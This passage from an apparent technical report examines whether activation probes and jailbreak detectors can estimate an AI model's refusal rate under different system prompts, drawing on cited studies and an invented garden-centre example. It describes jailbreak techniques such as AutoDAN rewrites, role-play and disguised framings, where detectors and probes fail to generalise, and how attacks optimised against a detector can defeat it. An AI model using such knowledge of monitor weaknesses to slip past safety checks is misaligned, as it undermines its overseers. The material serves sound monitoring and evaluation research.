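| Flagged | 119 | 291 | 410 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 577 | 590 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

The refusal rate has fallen to 13.2%, but the flag rate is still 41%, which is too high by (291 − 13)/1,000, or 27.8 points. The detector still catches 95% of the harmful requests. A stricter prompt would cause the opposite error. If the model refused 390 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, the refusal rate would be 69%, and the flag rate of 41% would be 28 points too low.

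### Nearly constant flags, very different behaviour

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the place in a prompt where refusal begins, then built a detector called SALO. They ran pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, and copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one to see whether the model would then refuse. Across 40 pairs, copying was most effective at causing refusal when the activations came from the middle layers at the token just after the harmful word. The effect was weaker at the last token of the prompt, where most refusal probes read activations.

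SALO therefore reads every token of the prompt across eleven middle layers. It slides small filters over this grid of activations and combines each filter's strongest response into one score. Each filter covers three layers and two, three or five tokens. Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two safety datasets, with the jailbreaks removed so that the test attacks would be new to it. They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound alarming, with harmful ones included for contrast.

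The table compares SALO's flags with the share of prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from the undefended model. That share is close to a refusal rate but can be higher, since an attack can also fail because the reply is useless. AutoDAN rewrites harmful requests as fluent jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain harmful requests: no harmful answer | Plain harmful requests: flagged | AutoDAN: no harmful answer | AutoDAN: flagged |
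|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.9% | 99.0% | 55.6% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 54.4% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0% | 99.0% | 3.2% | 98.8% |

SALO's flag rate stays between 98% and 100%, while the models range from almost complete resistance to almost none. Using the flag rate to estimate Mistral's refusal rate on AutoDAN prompts would give a figure at least 95 percentage points too high.

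In a smaller test of another attack on Qwen2.5 7B, Hu and colleagues report that SALO flagged 69 of 70 prompts. The model produced harmful content for 18 of the 70, including 17 that SALO had flagged. The model therefore refused at most 52 prompts (74%), while SALO flagged 99%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that SALO's score follows the model's own safety boundaries. They cite a borderline request to review a product that the writer had never used. The model answered it, and SALO scored it as safe. The Mistral results are hard to reconcile with this, because Mistral gave harmful answers to 35% of the plain harmful requests and SALO flagged nearly all of them.

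Reading the last token instead does not turn a detector into a refusal estimate. Hu and colleagues also tried a simple last-token projection, using the difference in means between unsafe and benign prompts and the same threshold rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged only 13% of plain harmful requests, although the model gave no harmful answer to about 97% of such requests. The projection ranked XSTest's harmful and harmless requests well, with an AUC of 0.90. It probably flagged so few harmful requests because the threshold has to be high to avoid flagging harmless requests that sound alarming. *Before the Last Token* (2026) provides some independent support for reading earlier tokens. In three models, it recovered information from the rest of the prompt that a last-token probe had missed.

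### A test made of disagreements

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score, read at the last token of the request, into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers and flags the request if the average is positive, which means the activations lie closer to the centre of known harmful requests than to that of harmless ones. The centres are computed from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

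Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Two of their test sets contain only requests that the model handled wrongly: harmless ones that it refused and harmful ones that it answered. The figures are the percentages that each detector classified correctly:

| Model | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 | Refused harmless: Latent Guard | Answered harmful: Llama Guard 3 | Answered harmful: Latent Guard |
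|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84.4 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 78.5 | 37.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 50.0 | 91.6 | 59.4 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in five of the six comparisons without needing a second model, although it did worse on some data from other sources. But every request in this table that it correctly classified as harmful or harmless would be a wrong prediction of refusal. It correctly classified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered, so as a refusal predictor it would have been right on only 6.1% of them.

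Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This stability is useful in a detector, which should keep working when the model's own safeguards fail. But it also means that the flag rate would stay about the same while the refusal rate fell sharply.

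### Detection in models that do not refuse

Some detectors work even in models with no refusal behaviour. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied eight models in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. Three were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse, and one was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed.

For each layer, they stacked the activations into a three-dimensional array X, indexed by prompt i, token position t and position j within the activation vector. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

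X[i,t,j] ≈ a₁[i]·b₁[t]·c₁[j] + … + a₂₀[i]·b₂₀[t]·c₂₀[j]

This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, a₁[i] to a₂₀[i], which say how strongly each pattern appears in it. A small classifier then used those numbers to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. It achieved high F1 scores in all eight models, often from the early layers. (F1 combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that are correct.)

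A classifier that works in a model without refusals cannot depend on a decision to refuse. In the altered Llama, the refusal rate should be close to zero however many prompts the classifier flags. The classifier may partly detect a style of writing, since most of the jailbreaks in the data used role-play or told the model to adopt a persona.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to choose which layers of the altered Llama to skip as it ran. With those layers skipped, 78 of 100 jailbreaks failed and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a proper answer. These figures measure the effect of the intervention, not the accuracy of detection. The 78 failures include cut-off and incoherent replies as well as refusals.

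A detector can even flag a prompt for its unusual framing, without measuring whether its goal is harmful. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful goals hidden by their framing, for example as research for a film script. They had GPT-4.1 combine many goals with many framings, and trained a small network to split an activation into a part for the goal and a part for the framing. Their detector, FrameShield, takes the framing part, removes the main ways in which the framings of about 1,200 benign prompts vary, and measures what is left. It flags the prompt if this remainder exceeds a threshold that 95% of benign prompts are expected to stay below.

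Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on their own collection of goals and framings. Its accuracy across eight models ranged from 74% to 94% when they chose the layer separately for each model, and from 58% to 82% when they always used the last layer. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, reached 59% to 75%.

Framing predicts refusal poorly. If a customer asks the garden centre's assistant how to poison a dog without disguising the request, a framing detector could let it through even though the model would refuse it. A system prompt that has the assistant play an experienced gardener might raise the framing score without changing any refusals.

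### The threshold decides how many requests are flagged

A detector's flag rate also depends on the threshold its designers choose. Hu and colleagues chose one that flags 10% of XSTest's harmless requests. If they had chosen 5% or 20%, the model would still have refused the same number of those requests.

A small change in a detector's threshold can greatly change how many jailbreaks it catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, across four models and twelve families of jailbreak. For one detector on Llama 2, loosening the threshold raised the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and the share of attacks caught in one family from 11% to 100%.

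At a false alarm rate of about 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families, although average AUCs reached 0.962. So a high AUC does not guarantee a high hit rate at a threshold that a company could use in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues interpret the hit rates as the share of attack prompts detected, not of harmful replies prevented. They tested only published attacks, and prompts optimized against a particular detector can defeat it.

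### Setting a harmfulness reading beside a refusal reading

The detectors show that activations contain safety-relevant information before the model begins to reply. The evidence covers several model families and very different ways of reading the activations. The harmfulness reading is the most useful part for someone studying system prompts, because it can help explain a change in the refusal rate.

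When a model refuses fewer harmful requests, it may no longer recognize the harm, or it may recognize the harm without acting on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. A model that no longer recognizes harm needs more or better safety training data, while one that still recognizes it needs a repair to the link between recognition and refusal.

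Comparing a harmfulness score taken at the end of the request with a refusal score taken at the end of the prompt can help distinguish kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high, while persuasion-based attacks sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found in three model families that when role-play reversed refusals, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but faded where the answer begins.

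An auditor could apply the same comparison to system prompts. Suppose the garden centre's request about poisoning a dog gives these invented scores, where a positive number means harmful in the first column and likely to be refused in the second:

| System prompt | Harmfulness score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Draft A | 0.28 | −0.15 |
| Draft B | −0.10 | −0.15 |

A refusal score alone would not distinguish the drafts, because the model will probably answer under both. Under Draft A, the harmfulness score is still high, so some instruction in the draft has probably suppressed the refusal, and the garden centre should look for it. Under Draft B, the harmfulness score has fallen along with the refusal score, perhaps because the draft describes all customers as licensed pest controllers, which makes the request look like a professional question.

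Comparing the same request under different system prompts also keeps the request's last token the same, which avoids one known weakness of harmfulness readings, their sensitivity to that token. But the evidence from Zhao and from Chowdhury comes from jailbreaks, not operators' system prompts, and much of it concerns averages over groups of requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes an attempt to separate the two explanations with a probe fitted elsewhere, but the attempt was withdrawn because the probe had not been validated well enough. Before relying on this diagnosis, the garden centre should sample replies under both drafts to confirm that refusals have fallen. It could then remove the suspect instruction from Draft A and see whether refusals return.

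## Testing a probe on system prompts and requests it has not seen

A company that plans to use a probe on next month's system prompt needs to know how accurate the probe will be on a held-out system prompt, meaning one that was not used to fit the probe, choose its layer or set its threshold. Most published accuracies come from an easier test, in which researchers randomly split their pooled examples, fit the probe to one part and test it on the other. The 89% in *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm*, for example, comes from such a split.

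### Why a random split is too easy

Suppose an auditor pairs each of 20 system prompts with each of 500 requests and sets aside a random fifth of the 10,000 pairs for testing. In a typical test pair, only the combination is new, because the fitting data contain the same system prompt with about 400 other requests and the same request under about 15 other system prompts.

A linear probe can do well on such a test by memorizing. Let m₁ to m₂₀ be the average activations under the 20 system prompts, and c₁ to c₂₀ any 20 numbers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 20 vectors are almost always linearly independent, so some list of weights w satisfies all 20 equations:

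w·mⱼ = cⱼ for j = 1, …, 20

The probe can therefore memorize a separate refusal level for each of the 20 system prompts, in which case its score for a 21st could be almost anything. A probe that had learned what makes a system prompt strict would also pass a test on a random split, so passing doesn't show which kind of probe the auditor has. The auditor effectively has 20 examples, rather than 10,000, for judging how the probe handles new system prompts.

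Requests raise the same problem, because a probe can learn to recognize the dataset a request came from. Collu and colleagues reduced this risk by grouping similar prompts before splitting them, but prompts from the same dataset could still end up in both the fitting and test sets. A harder test uses requests from datasets the probe was not fitted on.

### A collapse on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran that harder test on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes read the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt and separated harmful requests from harmless ones. For fitting, the harmless requests came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from a single safety dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The researchers then tested the probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and on HarmBench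 and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests classified correctly, as a range over the seven models:

| Harmful requests used for fitting | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

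Larger models did not help. A probe fitted on ForbiddenQuestions caught 15.2% of AdvBench in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4% in Llama 3.1 70B. Reading activations from the first or a middle layer did not help much either.

Wang and colleagues argue that the probes had learned surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Part of their evidence comes from naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short phrases appear in each class. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%, on requests from the same sources as the fitting data. Vocabulary was therefore enough to pass this test, so passing it is not evidence that the probes had learned anything more. The classifiers' accuracy doesn't prove that the probes themselves relied on vocabulary.

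In a more direct test, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to break up the sentence patterns, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. This is probably an unusually hard case, because the rewrites came from the datasets that had supplied the harmful fitting examples, so their sentence patterns had been labeled harmful during fitting. But the probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

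When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the answers were correct 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes, however, had not learned a way to separate safe from unsafe requests that worked on new data.

### Lost ordering or a shifted threshold?

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so the figures for them are hit rates at a fixed threshold. A hit rate can be low because the probe no longer scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones, which makes it useless. It can also be low because all the scores have dropped together. Harmful requests then still score higher, and lowering the threshold would fix the probe. An AUC would distinguish these causes, but Wang and colleagues report none for the new datasets.

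Their results on Dolly allow a rough check of whether a shifted threshold alone could explain the probe's performance. If harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, the probe should flag a larger share of them at any threshold. But in 14 of the 28 comparisons (seven models, two fitting sets and two harmful test sets), it flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones, which a shifted threshold can't produce by itself. In Gemma 3 27B, for instance, a probe fitted with BeaverTailsEval flagged 16.5% of HarmBench and 20.8% of Dolly.

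In the other 14 comparisons, the probes still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones. The BeaverTailsEval probe in Llama 3.1 8B flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 14.0% of Dolly. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these rates imply an AUC of about 0.73. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of AdvBench would then also flag about two-thirds of Dolly. The threshold explains part of the collapse, but most of these probes had also lost much of their ability to rank requests.

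The form of the requests may explain why. The harmful fitting sets are mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe fitted to Alpaca and one of the harmful sets could score well by separating questions from instructions, and would then classify AdvBench requests as harmless.

### Holding out one dataset among many

A probe fitted to a single harmful dataset is close to a worst case. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes. Fomin fitted a probe to all the datasets but one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. The table compares the resulting AUC with the AUC from random splits:

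| Model | Random splits | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The random splits obscured most of the difference between the models and how uneven the probes were. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of the fitting data, but only 42.8% of HarmBench, which also consists of plainly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' two probes caught 15% and 42% of AdvBench in the same model. More varied fitting data probably account for most of the improvement over those probes.

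Even the good result on AdvBench depended on having a similar dataset in the fitting data. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, the hit rate on the two combined fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. An auditor who leaves out one strict system prompt but fits the probe on three paraphrases of it would make the same mistake of testing on a prompt that closely resembles the fitting data.

Fomin's results show both causes of failure. Among the datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ordering was poor on some of them. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so on others the ordering was usable but the standard threshold of 0.5 was wrong. A small sample from the new setting can correct the threshold but not a poor ordering.

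A second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% by guessing. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could use the dataset as a shortcut to the label. This shortcut doesn't fully explain the results, because a gap of 12.5 points remained in five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets or training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset reduced accuracy the most, because those directions also carried some information about harmfulness. Removing the directions that identify the system prompt looks even less promising. Which dataset a request came from is irrelevant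 to whether it is harmful, but system prompts do cause refusals, and a probe has to detect differences between them to predict their effects.

No layer or token position was best for every dataset. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, moving the reading from the end of the user's message to the end of the chat template raised the hit rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of injected emails. Choosing the position from the test results would therefore overstate the probe's performance.

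### What has improved performance on new data

Adding training data for a probe helps mainly when it includes a kind of example that was missing. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes for three concepts in Gemma 3 27B: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. Within one kind, about ten generated examples typically gave half of the improvement that more data would eventually bring.

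Probes for some concepts transferred better than others to new kinds of conversation. A probe fitted to one kind of generated conversation and tested on the others had a typical AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. With real conversations, these figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Refusals under varied system prompts are probably most similar to instruction following, since the correct reply depends on what the operator has asked for.

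Checkervarty's transfer test is useful to an auditor because it needs no data from the new deployment. The auditor can fit a probe to one family of system prompts, such as those that limit the assistant to certain subjects, and test it on the other families. If the AUC stays close to 1, a few families are enough to train the probe on. If it drops towards 0.6, the auditor gains more by using requests on new families than on more examples of the old ones.

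Another approach is to ask the model to classify the input before reading its activation. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) put a short instruction to do this after the user's message and read the activation at the end of the instruction. The method then restores the model's saved computation to its state before the instruction, so the reply to the user doesn't change. They tested three models with whole datasets held out, and the instruction raised the AUC in 22 of 27 cases. The average gain was 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B, where the AUC was already high. On HarmBench, Llama's AUC rose from 81 to 91 points out of 100.

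The labels in the instruction hardly affected the ranking. Asking for class A or class B, with no explanation of either, worked about as well as asking for malicious or benign. David and Fomin take this as a partial answer to Wang and colleagues, because an instruction without attack vocabulary can't be helping the probe through trigger words. They don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. They describe the gain as better ranking, not better calibration, so the scores still couldn't be used as rates.

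It's unclear whether the method would work for refusals. A model that has just been asked to classify a message is in a different state from one that is about to answer it, and the reading might capture less of the system prompt's effect. An auditor could test this by comparing readings with and without the added instruction on held-out system prompts.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) limited each probe to three input numbers, which left it little room to store the peculiarities of a dataset. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as various characters, such as a spin doctor or a fact checker, and averaged the activations for each character. They then found the three directions along which those averages varied most and projected every activation onto them. Probes fitted to these projections detected deception and sycophancy better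 on most unfamiliar datasets than probes fitted to the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were fitted on.

An auditor could build such coordinates for refusals from the average activations under strict, permissive and narrowly limited system prompts. Mahadik and Skapars did not test refusals, and they averaged activations over replies the model had already written, so their result only suggests that this is worth trying.

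Google DeepMind faced the problem in a working product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers fitted them to short prompts and tested them on several kinds of prompt that were partly or wholly absent from the fitting data. They set each threshold on validation prompts that also differed from the test prompts, which is closer to real use than setting it on the test data. Four of the designs gave these error rates:

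| How the probe combines its readings of individual tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Highest single-token scores, with 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |

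A plain average of token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. In a 900,000-token prompt, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average. Taking the highest score avoids this but can cause false alarms, since a longer prompt has more tokens that might score highly by accident. The ten-token window balanced these two problems well, but it still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

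The researchers conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied fitting data to generalize broadly. Passing the prompts with uncertain scores, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced the errors further. A refusal probe that reads only the last token avoids the dilution caused by averaging over the prompt. But Karny and colleagues found that a system prompt's length can change a projection even when the prompt's meaning stays the same, so an auditor should test system prompts as long as those in use.

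### When the system prompt itself causes the shift

All of these tests changed the requests or the conversations around them. A new system prompt can also change how the model represents a request, so a direction fitted under one system prompt may fit less well under another.

*Representation engineering* is the practice of finding such directions and using them to monitor or control a model. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reported that the directions for traits such as assertiveness differ depending on which persona the model is playing when researchers extract them. The differences were consistent across traits and personas and corresponded to differences in how well probes worked. A probe fitted while the model plays the default assistant may therefore become less accurate as a system prompt moves the model away from that persona.

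A less accurate probe can still be useful, however. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked Gemma 3 27B to choose between pairs of tasks and estimated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They fitted a probe to these preferences with the model in its default state, then applied it while the model played other personas. On new tasks in the default state, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured preferences.

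The most informative test used an evil persona, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, whereas a probe that had only memorized what the assistant likes should have had a negative correlation. The probe had therefore responded to the persona in the right direction, but a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation. The researchers also found that probes were biased towards the persona they had been fitted on. A refusal probe with the same bias would underestimate the effect of an unusual system prompt.

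Gilg and colleagues also fitted a probe to the output of a separate model that represents only the text. When the persona changed from assistant to evil, the activation probe began scoring harmful tasks higher than harmless ones, while the text probe still scored the harmless ones higher. This is good evidence that the activations contained information about the persona's effect that the text probe missed. However, the study placed the persona instructions in the user's message and measured preferences between tasks, not refusals.

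A system prompt might also suppress refusals in layers after the one the probe reads. A compliant-persona direction did this when Zhong and Li added it to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 20. Removing the direction at layer 20 restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, but this is weak evidence because it largely undid the addition at the same layer. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and it restored the rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left the rate at 1.6%.

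Zhong and Li used the same system prompt throughout, so an auditor still has to check whether real system prompts have this effect. They could fit one probe to a middle layer and another to a late layer, then compare them on held-out system prompts. If the middle-layer probe consistently overestimates refusals under prompts that set a compliant persona, it is probably missing something that happens in later layers.

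### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Many operators want their assistant to stick to its job. If the garden centre adds a rule that the assistant may only discuss gardening, the model should decline to help with a customer's chemistry homework, even though the request is harmless.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how often models follow such rules. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should do and what it should refuse, and supplied a standard reply for questions outside its scope. The researchers then asked 50 English questions within each assistant's scope and 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions outside it. They also had a language model disguise the off-topic questions as relevant ones. These are the refusal rates for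 six of the models in English:

| Model | Questions within scope | Off-topic questions | Disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

A score that measured only harmfulness would be low for nearly all of these questions, so it would predict almost no refusals. For Qwen3 235B on undisguised off-topic questions, that prediction would be wrong by close to 99 percentage points. The text of the system prompt is not enough to predict the refusal rate either, since the rate varied between models from 8% to almost 100% with the same 21 prompts and the same questions. An auditor therefore has to fit the probe separately for each model.

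Refusal rates also varied with the assistant's role. Llama 3.3 70B refused 69.7% of off-topic questions on average across the 21 assistants, but 99.6% as a human resources assistant. Some of the other assistants must therefore have refused much less often, even though all the prompts followed a similar plan. After the human resources assistant had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate on undisguised ones fell to 53.0%, so a probe fitted to opening messages could be wrong about the rest of a conversation.

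To cover these refusals, the fitting data should include system prompts with different scopes and pair each question with both a prompt that allows it and one that doesn't. For example, the chemistry question could go to a school tutoring assistant as well as the garden centre's assistant. The judge must also label each assistant's standard reply to a disallowed question as a refusal, even if the reply contains no apology.

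Some evidence suggests that activations contain the information a probe would need. Lei and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between a model's activations under a system prompt and under the same prompt with its rules reversed. Adding this direction to Qwen3 4B's activations while it acted as a bank's assistant raised its refusal rate on off-topic questions from 50% to 70%. The researchers searched over layers and strengths for the best result, so the gain may be overstated. A direction that can change refusals also will not necessarily predict them.

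### A validation protocol

The failures above suggest a way to test a refusal probe before relying on it:

1. Group the system prompts into families. Paraphrases belong in the same family, and so do prompts with the same main purpose, such as limiting the assistant's scope.
2. Leave out one whole family and one or more whole sources of requests. Fit the probe to what remains.
3. Choose the layer, token position, penalty and any threshold using only the remaining families and sources. Fix these choices before looking at the test results.
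4. Predict the refusal rate of each left-out system prompt on the left-out requests, and compare it with a sampled estimate for the same requests.
5. Make the same comparison for two simpler predictions: one from a classifier that sees only the text of the system prompt and request, and the average refusal rate of the system prompts used for fitting.
6. Repeat the procedure until every family has been left out once.

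Repeating the test for every family takes little extra work. The auditor can reuse the same replies and activations, and refitting a logistic regression takes minutes at most.

It also helps to test new requests under familiar system prompts, and familiar requests under new system prompts. If the typical error is 1 point when both are familiar, 2 points when only the requests are new, and 7 points when only the system prompts are new, the main problem is new system prompts, and adding more sources of requests won't solve it.

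Comparing the probe with the simple predictions shows whether the activations are worth reading. A probe that can't beat the average rate has learned nothing useful about how system prompts differ. One that beats the average but not the text classifier may be using information available without access to the model's internals. Kwon and colleagues' comparison with text similarity served the same purpose. The text classifier should be reasonably strong and fitted to the same refusal labels, or the comparison will make the probe look better than it is.

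The auditor should also compare system prompts on the same requests. For n requests and two held-out system prompts s and t, with q for the probe's output, the predicted change in the refusal rate is:

predicted change = [(q(x₁,t) − q(x₁,s)) + … + (q(xₙ,t) − q(xₙ,s))] / n

Sampled replies to the same requests give the actual change. Using differences avoids the kind of misleading pooled correlation found in Walsh and Barkett's gambling study. The auditor can also check the individual terms request by request.

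These invented figures show what the results might look like for the garden centre. Each row is a system prompt from a different left-out family, tested on 1,000 harmless requests, some unrelated to gardening. The prompts used for fitting had an average refusal rate of 12%.

| Held-out system prompt | Sampled estimate | Activation estimate | Text-only estimate | Average of fitting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
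| Friendly shop assistant | 4% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Short answers | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Trust professional gardeners | 3% | 7% | 16% | 12% |
| Put safety first | 18% | 21% | 22% | 12% |
| Gardening questions only | 31% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Refuse when in doubt | 46% | 50% | 34% | 12% |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **6.5 points** | **7.8 points** | **13.7 points** |
| **Correlation with sampled estimate** | | **0.85** | **0.89** | **none (constant)** |

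The activation probe's mean error is about half that of the simple average, but only slightly lower than that of the text-only classifier. The text-only classifier has a higher correlation than the probe, so an auditor's choice between the two would depend on which measure they used.

The separate rows are more useful than either summary. The activation estimate is 3 to 5 points too high for five of the six system prompts, so it predicts changes between those five well. For example, going from the friendly prompt to the one that puts safety first raises the sampled rate by 14 points and the activation estimate by 12. But for the prompt that limits the assistant to gardening, the estimate is 19 points too low, probably because the fitting data lacked off-topic refusals. The garden centre should add several system prompts that limit the assistant to one subject, fit a new probe, and test it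 on others that were not used in the fitting.

Six families are too few to estimate the typical error precisely. The mean absolute error of 6.5 points has a standard error of about 2.5 points, mostly because of the one large miss. Sampling 10,000 requests instead of 1,000 would hardly reduce that standard error, because the uncertainty comes from variation in the probe's error between families. To better estimate the probe's error on a new system prompt, the auditor has to test it on more kinds of system prompt.

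## Turning a score into a rate with a small correction sample

An auditor can correct errors like those in the garden centre's activation estimates by sampling a small set of replies under the new system prompt, called a correction sample. These replies show how far off the probe is on average, and combining them with the activation readings can give a more precise estimate than the replies alone.

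### From a score to a probability

A logistic probe's score, w·h + b, estimates the log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusal. The logistic curve converts a score of 0 to a probability of 50%, 2.2 to 90% and −2.2 to 10%. Changing the intercept b shifts every request's log-odds by the same amount. A projection onto the refusal direction must be multiplied by a slope and added to an intercept before the curve can convert it to a probability.

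Suppose a calibrated probe, whose probabilities match observed frequencies, gives 600 requests a 5% chance of refusal and 400 requests a 40% chance. The model should then refuse about 30 of the first group and 160 of the second, or 19% of all 1,000. The average of the 1,000 probabilities is also 19%, because it weights each group's refusal rate by the group's size.

Counting the requests above a threshold gives a different rate. With a threshold of 50%, the count is zero. With a threshold of 30%, it is 400, or 40% of the requests. No threshold gives 19% here, because a threshold treats every request as either certain to be refused or certain to be answered.

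An average can also be right when the individual probabilities are wrong. If the true chances in the two groups were 10% and 32.5%, the rate would still be 19%. Fitting a logistic regression with an unpenalized intercept makes the errors y − q sum to zero on the fitting data, so the average prediction there equals the observed refusal rate. This match is therefore no evidence that the probe will be right under a new system prompt.

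### What probe studies report about calibration

Most of the probe results discussed so far are accuracies or AUCs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* evaluates its probes with a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks at a chosen threshold. These measures suit a detector, but they don't show whether the average of a probe's outputs can be used as a rate.

Studies that do measure calibration often use the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of examples in each bin. The error in an estimated rate on the same examples can't be larger than this average, and it can be much smaller because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

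In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognize correct answers to medical questions. They fitted the probes to facts written in textbook prose and tested them on different facts, written either in the same style or as patient questions, clinical notes and slang. Changing the style lowered the AUC by only about 0.10, but the calibration error averaged 0.341 over four models and four styles, and the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00.

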